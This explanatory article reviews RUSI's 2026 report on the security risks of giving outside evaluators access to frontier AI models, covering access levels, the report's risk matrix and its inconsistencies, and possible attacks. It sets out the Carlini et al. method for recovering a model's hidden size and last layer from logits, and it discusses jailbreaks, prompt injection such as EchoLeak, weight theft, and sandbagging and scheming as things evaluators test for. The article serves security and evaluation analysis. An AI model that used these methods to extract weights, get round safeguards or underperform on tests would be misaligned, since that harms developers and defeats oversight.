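# RUSI's warning that outside testing of frontier AI models creates security risks

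## What is third-party evaluation of AI models?

Third-party evaluation is the testing of an AI model by an organisation other than the company that built it. Testers may examine what the model can do, how it tends to behave, or whether its safeguards work. Developers also test their own models, usually with more knowledge of how the models work, but outside testers have no product to launch and may bring methods or specialist knowledge that the company lacks. Outside testers need some form of access to the model, and in May 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, published a report on the security of that access.

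Most of this testing concerns frontier models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model, typically a large language model, at the leading edge of capability. Its examples are GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three are closed models, which customers can use but cannot download. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it without asking the developer, so evaluators have to negotiate access mainly for closed models.

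### What a model consists of

A large language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and produces its answer one token at a time. Its weights are the many billions of numbers, set during training, that determine its output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer. As the model processes text, each layer computes intermediate numbers called activations. Unlike the weights, these change with each input.

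At the last step the network gives every possible next token a raw score, its logit. A standard formula turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

*pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)*

If only three tokens were possible and their logits were 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and an ordinary user sees only the token drawn. Researchers often work with the logarithms of the probabilities (log-probabilities), because adding them for every token in an answer gives the log-probability of the whole answer.

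Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. It changes the weights and can add a skill or remove a behavior such as refusing dangerous requests. Most outsiders reach a closed model through an API (application programming interface). Their program sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back, while the weights stay on those servers.

Hurel and colleagues distinguish the model, which is the trained network, from the system a company builds by adding a user interface, data connections and safety filters. One model can underlie many systems with quite different risks, such as a homework helper and a coding agent with permission to run commands on a server. Both the model and the system can have safeguards. The model is trained to refuse harmful requests, and separate classifiers in the system screen inputs and outputs.

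### Who the evaluators are

The private and non-profit evaluators are few and mostly specialised. METR, a non-profit, measures the extent to which models can carry out substantial tasks on their own, among other things. Irregular focuses on cybersecurity. Apollo Research looks for scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as a model covertly working against its developer to pursue goals nobody intended. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on auditing for safety and security.

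In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, described three uses for outside evaluators in *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They can check whether a company's own tests were sound, apply different methods to the same safety claims, or supply expertise and staff that the company is short of. The Forum conceded that few organisations could yet do this rigorously and securely.

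Governments have set up their own testing bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has had partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which private evaluators can rarely offer.

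The US centre is small for that workload. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has stopped publishing its research and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### What they test for

Hurel and colleagues list four kinds of assessment. A dangerous capability assessment tests whether a model could enable large-scale harm, for instance by helping someone develop a biological weapon or by automating a cyberattack. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published before taking its present name in February 2025, describes how the institute's staff run such tests. The least demanding method is a set of questions, with a second language model marking the answers against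 a guide written by human experts. In a more demanding method, the testers run the model as an agent. They add scaffolding, which is software that lets the model use tools and run commands, and set it a task with many steps. To test cyber skills, they often use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the agent must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer. These exercises are easy to score because the agent either finds the text or does not.

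Propensity assessments test what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. For example, a model may be able to deceive people but rarely do so. Evaluators look for deception, sabotage, flattery, or reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

In safeguard testing, evaluators act as attackers. They try jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a web page or document that the model will read. Human uplift evaluations measure how much a model helps people perform a task. Researchers give some people the model and others only existing tools such as internet search, then compare how well the two groups do. They must design the task carefully so that it is harmless but the results still provide evidence about a harmful one.

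These methods take very different amounts of time and effort. AI Security Institute staff planned their work in tiers, so that a worrying result from a few days of automated testing would lead to one or two weeks of manual work. If they were still concerned, several weeks of expert probing and perhaps an uplift study would follow. They also warned that the science was too young for a clean result from an outside evaluation to certify a system as safe.

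### Testing before and after release

Evaluators who test a model before release usually work on a checkpoint, a version saved during development. Testing at this stage is useful because the company can still delay the launch or strengthen the safeguards. Testing after release covers the product that people use. It also covers later changes, such as when a developer connects the model to web search or outsiders discover a new way to bring out abilities that earlier tests missed.

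Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may already have been using the model internally for some time, and the most severe risks may arise during that use. This has begun to change. METR began receiving employee-like access at Anthropic in October 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

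Evaluators often ask for a model with its safeguards weakened or switched off, and NIST confirms that developers "frequently" supply one to the US centre. If a model refuses to write attack code, the tester cannot tell whether it is able to write it, and an attacker who finds a jailbreak could use that ability. AI Security Institute staff therefore wanted both the public version and a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. They also wanted to be able to turn off filters and fine-tune the model. Running the same test on both versions gives some idea of how effective the safeguards are.

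### Three levels of access

"Access" can mean many things, and evaluators and companies long lacked a common way to describe it. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which the RUSI authors adopted. Each level covers what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. Each higher level includes everything in the one below.

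| | AL1: black-box | AL2: grey-box | AL3: white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The model** | Send queries and read the outputs, including the chain of thought; use checkpoints and helpful-only versions; switch filters on and off | Fine-tune on the evaluator's own data; change how the software picks tokens; see log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Full access to activations, gradients and logits; fine-tune towards an objective of the evaluator's choosing; test the filters separately |
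| **Information** | System prompt and tools; topics in and left out of the training data; the safeguards and how well they perform; brief statements about the company's own tests | Settings used when the model runs; a detailed account of how the company tested it | Full internal test reports and transcripts; contents of the training data; filter thresholds; rules on employees' access |
| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
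| **Might suit** | A minor update, or a model that poses low risk | A significant jump in capability | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out on the way to an answer, and the system prompt is the developer's standing instructions to it. Gradients show how a small change in the model's internal numbers would alter its output. A company can mix levels, for example by combining AL2 access to the model with AL1 information.

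Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model could help someone break into a company's network. At AL1, the evaluator builds a practice network, hides flags in it, and has the helpful-only version attack it with the filters off. The number of flags found gives a first estimate of the model's ability. Where the model fails, its chain of thought may show whether it misunderstood the target or declined to continue. The evaluator then repeats the test on the public version, with the filters on, to see how much of that ability an ordinary user could reach. Even this level of access allows more than the label "black-box" suggests. But the evaluator can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts, so the test might miss one that would have worked.

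With AL2, the evaluator can also fine-tune the model on worked solutions to other break-ins to imitate a determined attacker. If the score then rises sharply, the first estimate was too low. Log-probabilities help measure rare successes. Suppose the whole attack depends on one command, which the model gets right with a probability of 1 in 1,000. A hundred trial runs would miss it about 90% of the time, but the log-probability gives the figure directly. That figure would matter to an attacker who can automate a few thousand attempts. The filters' responses show which malicious requests the safeguards caught and which they missed.

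At AL3 the evaluator can examine the model's internal workings. A model might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, and its answers alone may not reveal this. With access to the activations, the evaluator can train a simple detector, called a probe, to look for internal patterns that go with deliberate failure. With gradients, the evaluator can search systematically for changes to the model's internal state that bring out hidden hacking skill, rather than guessing at prompts as at AL1. The evaluator can also read the transcripts of the company's own cyber tests and check whether its conclusions follow. This access would matter most for closed models, but Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet piloted it on one. Their evidence for these white-box methods came from openly available models.

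The two papers describe the scale differently. Hurel and colleagues place the raw chain of thought at AL2 and include full access to the weights in AL3. The original scale places the chain of thought at AL1 and does not list handing over the weights at any level. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators could do white-box work through an API, with the weights still on the developer's servers, or on the company's premises. The difference over weights matters a lot for security, because a person who holds the weights can copy them.

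Deeper access gives an evaluator a better chance of finding a dangerous ability before someone else does, but it also exposes more for an intruder or a dishonest insider to steal or misuse.

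## What did the RUSI report find, and on what basis?

Hurel and colleagues tried to map how much more is exposed when outside testers get deeper access to a model, and to what kind of harm, so that developers could protect access instead of refusing it. They relied mainly on the judgement of experts who met in three online workshops, backed by published research and news of past incidents. They did not audit any evaluator's security, so the report cannot show how well a particular organisation guards the access it has.

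### How RUSI made the report

The report came out of the Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce (SAFA Taskforce), a group of evaluators, security specialists and developers' staff that RUSI brought together. Google sponsored the project. RUSI describes the meetings as closed-door and invitation-only on the project's web page, *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce*.

The workshops ran from October to December 2025. One covered how to think about the risks of outside evaluation, another covered the risks of particular types of test and access, and the last covered ways to reduce those risks. Through the workshops and individual consultations, the authors drew on 39 experts from companies, government and civil society. Between workshops, participants commented on drafts of the risk table and the list of safeguards. In January and February 2026, taskforce participants and some additional specialists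 reviewed the paper. The authors call this peer review, although some of the reviewers had helped to produce the work.

Closed meetings may make it easier for people from rival companies to talk about their own weak points, but they also prevent readers from seeing who argued for what. Hurel and colleagues describe no voting or scoring procedure and do not say how often the experts disagreed about a rating.

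The authors' background is in security. At RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel studies cyber diplomacy and the response to cyber incidents, and Elijah Glantz studies organised crime and illicit finance. Daniel Cuthbert runs cybersecurity research for the Santander banking group and co-wrote a widely used guide to testing the security of web applications. They presumably relied on the workshops for knowledge of how model testing works in practice.

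RUSI's taskforce included members with an interest on both sides of the access question. RUSI lists 18 members, including its own staff. Two work for Google or Google DeepMind, and Google decides how much access outsiders get to its Gemini models. No other member gives a frontier developer as an employer, though one represents the Frontier Model Forum. The list also includes people from METR, Irregular, AVERI and FAR.AI, which would all benefit from wider access.

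The authors state in the report that their views are not necessarily Google's. RUSI says in *Funding*, its general funding statement, that it chooses its own research topics and rejects funding incompatible with its independence. The conclusions also do not look designed to please a sponsor, since they offer little support to a developer that wants an excuse to keep evaluators out. Sponsorship could still have influenced the choice of question. The report examines what can go wrong when a developer lets evaluators in, but does not compare this with the risk from the developer's own employees or ordinary customers.

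### What the report covers

Hurel and colleagues considered only closed frontier models, before and after release, and left out open-weight models and models built for a narrow purpose. They also considered access only for evaluation companies and independent researchers. Read strictly, that excludes government bodies such as Britain's AISI and the US centre, which do a large share of the testing. They did not compare testing methods, so the report does not show whether the tests work.

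The report leaves out open-weight models. This makes sense in a study of access, but it means the report cannot show how much of the total danger from AI misuse arises through evaluators. Hurel has since criticised the wider debate for a similarly narrow focus. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a RUSI commentary from June 2026, she wrote that concentrating on closed models gives "a myopic view of where capability and risk actually reside." She argued that the software around a model and the skill of its operator matter a great deal, and that open-weight models have narrowed the gap with closed ones.

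The report also limits the sources of harm it considers. It distinguishes deliberate attacks by people, accidents, and misbehaviour by the model itself, such as scheming, but focuses only on the part humans play in attacks and accidents. It notes that model misbehaviour can combine with both, but neither its risk categories nor its ratings include a model that breaks out of a test or attacks another system of its own accord.

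### The main findings

The central finding is that outside access to frontier models has no common rules. Developers have their own practices, evaluators have their own methods, and they settle terms in private agreements. Security expectations vary between agreements, and terms such as "adequate access" can mean different things to developers and evaluators. When Hurel and colleagues wrote, no international standard covered such access. They mention OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which vets security researchers before giving them more permissive models, but it applies only to cybersecurity.

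Hurel and colleagues say this leads to a stalemate in which developers restrict access because they worry about leaks, and evaluators then lack the information they need for a good assessment. Neither side can easily point to a recognised set of precautions that would resolve the problem.

The report has better evidence on uneven access and unsettled vocabulary than on security. On access, it cites a British government paper of September 2025, which reported that evaluators struggle to get the information they need, and academic work that found companies' policies differed widely, with some giving outsiders almost no access to unreleased models. Published documents readily confirm that the vocabulary is unsettled. On security, the report doesn't compare contracts side by side, or survey the rules that developers impose on evaluators and how well evaluators follow them. "Inconsistent" is a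 fair summary of what well-placed people told the authors, but the report doesn't show how large the differences are or whether the laxest arrangements are dangerous.

The RUSI report acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical, inferred from how current models work, and that companies disclose few incidents. No comprehensive system exists for publicly reporting the misuse of models. The shortage of known cases is therefore weak evidence that evaluators' access is safe, though it is no evidence that the access is unsafe.

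Hurel and colleagues recommend matching the protection to the type of access. They say outside testing needs "not a blanket restriction but a shared, risk-informed framework", built from common terms, shared security practices and regular learning from incidents. Their top recommendation in the online summary is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation.

### The risk categories

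Hurel and colleagues sort the dangers into seven categories, plus an eighth for what an attacker might do with the model in the end:

- Model theft: an attacker gets a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation, which means training another model on the first one's outputs.
- Capability reconstruction: an attacker learns enough about the training methods and data to build a similar model.
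- Model manipulation: an attacker alters the model itself, for instance by planting a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour.
- Jailbreak or safety bypass: an attacker gets round the safeguards without changing the model. This category includes prompt injection.
- Accidental exposure: someone reveals sensitive material by mistake.
- Credential compromise: an attacker uses an authorised person's password, key or token.
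- Access persistence: access goes on working after the authorised period has ended, and someone exploits it.
- Weaponisation: an attacker uses the model's abilities to do real harm, such as automating the search for targets before a cyberattack.

Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. Using an evaluator's stolen password to copy a model's weights, for example, is both credential compromise and model theft. They treat stolen credentials and lingering access as cross-cutting because these can lead to almost any of the others. They illustrate every category with a real incident, but warn that the incidents did not necessarily involve evaluators.

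### The Access–Risk Matrix

The most original part of the report is the Access–Risk Matrix, a table that maps types of access to these risks. Hurel and colleagues intend it for use when an outsider asks for access. A developer would find the row for that type of access, see which risks it affects most, and choose precautions accordingly.

A HIGH rating means that the access is a primary mechanism for the threat and that the attack would be significantly harder without it. MED means that the access meaningfully helps but is not the primary mechanism. LOW means that its contribution is indirect or limited. The report does not define N/A, which presumably means that there is no relevant connection.

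| Type of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query and inference (AL1–AL2) | MED | LOW | N/A | HIGH | MED | LOW | MED | MED |
| Model internals, read (AL2–AL3) | HIGH | MED | N/A | MED | MED | HIGH | MED | N/A |
| Model internals, write (AL2–AL3) | MED | N/A | HIGH | HIGH | HIGH | MED | MED | HIGH |
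| Configuration (AL1–AL2) | N/A | N/A | LOW | MED | N/A | MED | MED | MED |
| Training data (AL2–AL3) | N/A | HIGH | MED | LOW | MED | HIGH | MED | N/A |
| Evaluation data and results (AL1–AL2) | N/A | MED | LOW | MED | LOW | HIGH | MED | N/A |
| Environment and scaffolding (AL1–AL2) | N/A | N/A | N/A | MED | N/A | N/A | N/A | HIGH |
| Computing infrastructure (AL2–AL3) | MED | LOW | MED | LOW | MED | MED | HIGH | HIGH |

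"Configuration" covers settings such as the system prompt. "Environment and scaffolding" covers the tools, network connections and login tokens that let a model act on other systems.

Query access, the ordinary case, is rated HIGH only for jailbreaks, which makes sense because attackers normally find jailbreaks by trying prompts. Theft is rated MED because someone could systematically collect answers and use them for distillation. Weaponisation is also MED because a tester's notes on dangerous abilities, or a working jailbreak, could spread to people who would use them. Credential compromise is MED because evaluators might leak or share their logins, and persistence is MED because an account that stays open lets its holder gather information over a long period. Reconstruction is LOW because probing a model reveals what it can do but little about how the company built it. Accidental exposure,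 in which a tester unintentionally discloses a weakness in the safeguards, is also LOW. Manipulation is N/A because asking questions does not change the weights.

Customers pose most of those dangers too. Anyone who pays for an API account can look for jailbreaks or save outputs for distillation. Evaluators add to the risk mainly when they get something customers do not, such as log-probabilities, an unreleased checkpoint or a version with its safeguards off. The matrix does not include a separate rating for this added risk, although that is what a developer deciding whether to give an evaluator access would most want to know.

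Write access means permission to change the model, from fine-tuning it to editing its weights directly. Four of its ratings are HIGH:

- For manipulation, the authors list poisoned data, backdoors and the removal of safety controls.
- For jailbreaks, they point out that fine-tuning can undo the training that makes a model refuse.
- For weaponisation, the worry is that an attacker could later trigger a backdoor to cause harm.
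- For persistence, it is that someone whose access never ended could go on making unauthorised changes.

RUSI rates the risk of theft through write access as medium, giving the example of an attacker who strips out the safety training and then copies the weights. Accidental exposure is also medium, because an experiment might have unforeseen effects, including new abilities. So is credential compromise, since an attacker with a stolen account might use it to gain wider privileges. Only reconstruction is marked as not applicable. RUSI concludes that write access carries the highest risk, and the ratings support this, since no other type of access has more than two high ratings.

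### Problems with the matrix

As defined, the ratings measure only how much a type of access contributes to an attack, although Hurel and colleagues introduce the matrix as a guide to how access affects the "likelihood or severity" of each risk. A HIGH rating for jailbreaks under query access therefore does not mean that evaluators are likely to misuse jailbreaks, or that a jailbreak would do more damage than a theft rated MED. A developer would have to estimate the probability and the damage separately. *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, RUSI's own account of its launch event, describes the experts as classifying risks such as credential compromise as low, medium or high, as though each risk had its own level regardless of the type of access.

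A more practical problem is that each row of the matrix covers two access levels but has only one set of ratings. Write access might mean fine-tuning through an API at AL2, but direct control of the weights at AL3. An evaluator who fine-tunes a separate copy through an API cannot directly take the weights, and the changes reach the public only if they are carried into the released version. Someone with direct control of the weights could steal or manipulate the model much more easily, yet both evaluators are rated MED for theft and HIGH for manipulation. Hurel and colleagues present the matrix as addressing the trade-off between deeper access and greater risk, but a developer cannot use it to see how much risk they would add by moving an evaluator from AL2 to AL3.

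The report's ranking of the safest types of access is also shaky. It lists query access and evaluation data as the lowest overall. If HIGH counts as 3, MED as 2, LOW as 1 and N/A as 0, query access scores 13, the same as training data, and evaluation data scores 11. Configuration, with 9, and environment and scaffolding, with 5, both score lower. The claim looks better if one averages only the rated cells, because query access, evaluation data and configuration all fall between 1.8 and 1.9, but configuration is still the lowest. These scores are crude, since the labels are ranks and not measurements, but the report gives no other way to work out an overall level.

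The report counts access types inconsistently, though this does little harm. The executive summary gives six, the chapter on the matrix gives seven, and the matrix itself has eight rows. The count of seven matches an earlier list that combines training and evaluation data, which the matrix lists separately.

The matrix also differs in substance from a simpler table earlier in the report, which links each type of access to risks without rating them. The table lists credential compromise first among the risks of environment and scaffolding access, which explicitly includes authentication tokens, but the matrix marks that combination N/A. The table also links training and evaluation data to model theft, on the grounds that the data could support an attempt at replication. By the report's own definition, that indirect help should earn at least a LOW, but both rows are marked N/A. The same problem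 occurs with configuration and capability reconstruction.

The treatment of cross-cutting risks is harder to defend. Hurel and colleagues write that credential compromise and access persistence amplify threats "across every access type and level," but four cells in the matrix columns for those two risks are marked N/A. One is persistence for read access to model internals, even though an evaluator whose permission had lapsed could still view, and perhaps copy, the weights. Another is persistence for training data, although the report's own example of lingering access is a contractor's open folder of guidance for fine-tuning Anthropic's models. A developer who relied on the matrix alone might conclude that ending access on time matters less in these cases, which is the opposite of the report's recommendation.

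They also say that citations in the cells let readers separate well-documented risks from theoretical ones. Of the 47 cells with a rating, only 16 have a citation, and none of those is in the columns for credentials or persistence. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a rating in those two columns reflects a documented danger in AI evaluation or a reasonable guess. The uncited ratings may still be right, since security specialists have long experience of stolen passwords and forgotten accounts.

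The authors anticipated some of this criticism. They call the ratings "merely indicative rather than conclusive" and say others may reclassify them for a particular context. They also use the contrast between training and evaluation data to illustrate how subjective the levels are. They say the matrix should be revised as organisations collect data on real threats and as developers, evaluators and security experts work through possible attacks together. That is a reasonable answer to doubts about whether a cell should be MED or HIGH, but it does not excuse the contradictions between tables, which the authors could correct without new data. For now, the matrix is more useful as a list of questions to ask before granting access than as a ranking of dangers.

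### How the press reported it

The technology news site The Register covered the report in alarming terms. According to *AI safety tests may be creating new risks, think tank warns*, a page on the news aggregator PulseAugur, The Register's headline was that safety tests "may be creating the very risks they're meant to stop." The line below it described outsiders' access as governed by "patchy controls and a hope nobody dangerous gets in."

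"Patchy" is a fair word for arrangements that differ between companies and have no common standard, but the remark about hope goes further than the evidence. Hurel and colleagues found that developers lack shared rules, not that they lack rules altogether. One developer may vet evaluators carefully and cut off their accounts on time while another does neither, and the researchers did not check. The headline is partly supported, since access opens routes that would not otherwise exist. Showing that testing makes things worse overall would require weighing those routes against the dangers that testing uncovers, which the report does not do. PulseAugur's AI-written summary moves further from the source because it attributes the risks to "testing methods", which the researchers deliberately did not examine.

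The trade site Compare the Cloud reported the basic facts accurately, including the three workshops and the 39 experts. Hurel and colleagues mostly describe gaps in knowledge and standards, calling the risks "poorly mapped and inadequately standardised," but the article's title, *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, suggests that somebody had inspected those evaluations and found security flaws. The article also called the matrix a tool for "quantifying" exposure, although it contains only verbal ratings. It warned that evaluators may keep access indefinitely after they stop needing it. Hurel and colleagues treat this as a serious risk, but they document no case of an evaluator's access to a frontier model outlasting its authorised period.

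RUSI has also published arguments for giving outside evaluators more access to these models. According to RUSI, participants at the event on 12 May said that testing through an API alone was becoming inadequate for advanced models, partly because a model may recognise a test and change how it behaves. They thought evaluators might need to see the raw chain of thought and the model's internal representations. In RUSI's June commentary, Hurel also argued that evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated.

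## How could an outsider's access be turned into an attack?

RUSI's matrix describes how each attack would work in only a few words. Some attacks need only permission to send prompts, while others need a copy of the weights or permission to change them. The attacks also vary widely in how much easier they would be for an evaluator than for an ordinary customer.

### Training a copy on the model's answers

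*AI Insights*, British government guidance updated in March 2026, presents distillation as an ordinary engineering technique. Very large models are slow and expensive to run, so engineers can train a smaller model (the student) on the answers of a large one (the teacher) and use it for some of the work.

To distill someone else's model, an attacker writes a large and varied set of prompts, sends them to that model (the teacher) through its API, and trains another model (the student) on the answers. This takes an account, money for the queries and a base model to train, but no break-in. The student gains similar abilities on the kinds of prompts in the set, but its weights differ from the teacher's, and it may do much worse on other kinds of prompts.

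Distillation works, but it is less clear how closely a student model can match a frontier model if the attacker must keep queries few enough to escape notice. OpenAI alleged in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models, but that allegation involved ordinary API accounts, not an evaluator's.

An evaluator can learn more from each query than a customer can. In the earlier three-token example, with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, someone who sees only the token drawn would need about 2,200 draws to estimate the first probability with a standard error of one percentage point. Someone with log-probabilities gets the exact figure from one query, and can train the student to match the whole distribution. The raw chain of thought also helps, because the student can imitate the steps as well as the result. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research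 organisation RAND, mentions learning from such explanations as a newer form of distillation. Evaluators also routinely send large automated batches of strange prompts, which probably makes a distillation attempt harder to spot.

The developer, though, knows who its evaluators are and has a contract with them. A company that wanted to distil a rival's model would usually find it easier to open a lot of customer accounts.

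### Recovering part of the network from its scores

Distillation imitates a model's behaviour. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) instead extracted some of the actual weights of commercial models through the public API. Providers have since made the attack harder, but it remains relevant to outside testing because an evaluator may receive the scores it depends on.

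After processing a prompt *p*, a language model has condensed it into a hidden vector *g(p)*, a list of *h* numbers. The last layer is a fixed matrix *W* with one row for each token in the vocabulary and *h* columns. Multiplying the two gives the logits:

*z = W · g(p)*

The vocabulary is much larger than *h*. In the largest version of Meta's LLaMA, for example, 32,000 logits come from only 8,192 hidden numbers, so the logits cannot vary freely.

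A toy model with *h* = 2 and five tokens shows why this gives the model away. Suppose an attacker sends three prompts:

| Token | Row of *W* (secret) | Logit, prompt 1 | Logit, prompt 2 | Logit, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | (2, −1) | 3 | −1 | 7 |
| E | (−1, 2) | 0 | 5 | −5 |

The hidden vectors, also secret, are (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, −1). Token D's first logit, for instance, is 2 × 2 + (−1) × 1 = 3. The attacker sees only the three columns of logits, but can notice that in every row the third is twice the first minus the second. A fourth prompt would also give a mixture of the first two columns, because any pair of hidden numbers is some mixture of (2, 1) and (1, 3). The rank of a table is the smallest number of its columns from which all the others can be mixed. The rank stays at 2 however many more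 prompts the attacker sends, so *h* must be 2.

The same holds at full size. If the attacker collects *n* logit vectors as the columns of a matrix *Q*, and *H* is the matrix of the hidden vectors behind them, then

*Q = W · H*, so *rank(Q) ≤ h*

The two are equal if *W* and *H* both have rank *h*, which is very likely once the attacker has sent more than *h* varied prompts. Computers round numbers, so the columns never match perfectly. The attacker therefore calculates the singular values of *Q*, which measure how far the data spread in each independent direction, and looks for the point where they drop sharply. Carlini and colleagues tried this on six openly available models and came within one of the true size for five. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, and then found that the model actually uses only 757 dimensions.

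The logits also reveal *W* itself, with one ambiguity. In the toy case, the first two columns of logits equal *W · G*, where *G* is the 2 × 2 matrix made up of the first two hidden vectors. The attacker doesn't know *G*, so they can't work out *W* exactly. More prompts don't fully resolve this, because a model with a different *W* and correspondingly adjusted hidden vectors would produce the same logits. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains how an attacker can narrow the possibilities. The model's final normalisation step puts the hidden vectors on a sphere, so the logits lie on a stretched sphere (an ellipsoid). Fitting the ellipsoid's shape leaves only a rotation or reflection unknown.

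No provider that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned complete logits, but some APIs gave log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bonus to the logits of tokens they chose. The researchers gave four tokens a bonus large enough to put them in the top five with the token that was already most likely. They then took the difference between each one's log-probability and that token's, and subtracted the bonus. By repeating this for the whole vocabulary, four tokens at a time, they could reconstruct all the logits for a prompt, apart from a constant that does not matter. This takes 25,000 queries per prompt for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

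OpenAI gave permission for tests on five of its models and confirmed that the sizes were right:

| OpenAI model | Hidden size *h* | Cost of finding *h* | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

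OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Among other defences, Carlini and colleagues suggested refusing queries that combine the bonus with log-probabilities, because the attack costs about ten times as much without that combination.

The stolen layer is a small part of a model. For the largest LLaMA, it would be about 262 million of the 65 billion numbers, or 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to continue to the next layer, because the calculations there are not simple multiplications, and they knew of no immediate practical use for the layer they had. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* looks one layer deeper but detects only a narrowing in the network, which is far from a working copy. Among the experts RAND interviewed, some thought extracting a model through queries was very easy and others thought it was obviously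 infeasible.

An evaluator with complete logits would need far fewer queries for this attack. For a model the size of babbage, slightly more than 2,048 logit vectors would be enough, while the researchers needed up to 4 million queries through the public API to find the width and up to 40 million to find the last layer. RUSI's version of the access scale provides logits at AL2. This attack alone is a poor reason to withhold them, because the evaluator could steal only the model's width and last layer, and a developer that grants AL2 access may disclose some of the architecture anyway.

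### Tricking the model without changing it

A jailbreak also needs only prompts, and customers regularly find jailbreaks. An evaluator who can switch the filters on and off, or see how they respond, can find jailbreaks faster by learning which safeguard stopped each attempt. Access to gradients can make the search systematic. Anyone who learns of a jailbreak found this way may then be able to use it on the public product.

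An attacker using prompt injection may not need an account, only a place to leave instructions where someone else's model will read them. The damage depends on what the model can access. A chatbot might write a misleading summary, while an agent with access to files might send them to the attacker. Hurel and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, in which a single email with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak private data. The same kind of attack could work in a test environment if the model being tested has login tokens and reads material from outside.

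Evaluators who have a helpful-only version of a model don't need a jailbreak, and neither does anyone who takes over their account. The intruder could get help with a cyberattack without copying the model's weights. An ordinary customer's account doesn't give this kind of access. This seems a more practical worry than the theft of a layer, although the access lasts only as long as the intruder can stay connected.

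### Copying the weights

RAND calls weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company because they combine the results of its computing power, data and research. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the structure of the weights. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Nobody could monitor the thief's use of the model, cut off access or restore safeguards the thief had removed.

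How an attacker would steal a model's weights depends on where the evaluator does the testing. If the weights are on the evaluator's own machines, a dishonest employee or an intruder only has to copy the files. If the weights stay with the developer and the evaluator works through an interface, the attacker must either find a flaw in that interface or use the evaluator's access to get further into the developer's network. RAND expected frontier models to take up terabytes. An unauthorised transfer of that size is easier to notice but not necessarily slow, because one terabyte takes a little over two hours at a gigabit per second.

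RAND interviewed 32 experts from security, government and AI companies, and compiled 38 ways of stealing model weights in nine categories. Most have precedents in real attacks, though generally on other kinds of systems. They range from guessing passwords to armed break-ins, and one uses a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip that gives remote control of a computer. Several could apply to an evaluator, including suppliers with access to sensitive information, bribed staff, access approved by an organisation's own leaders, and extra copies of the weights that are less secure than the original, which a thief could take without getting past the developer's protections.

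To connect precautions with opponents, RAND defined five security levels. Each includes all the measures of the one below:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack indiscriminately | Multifactor authentication |
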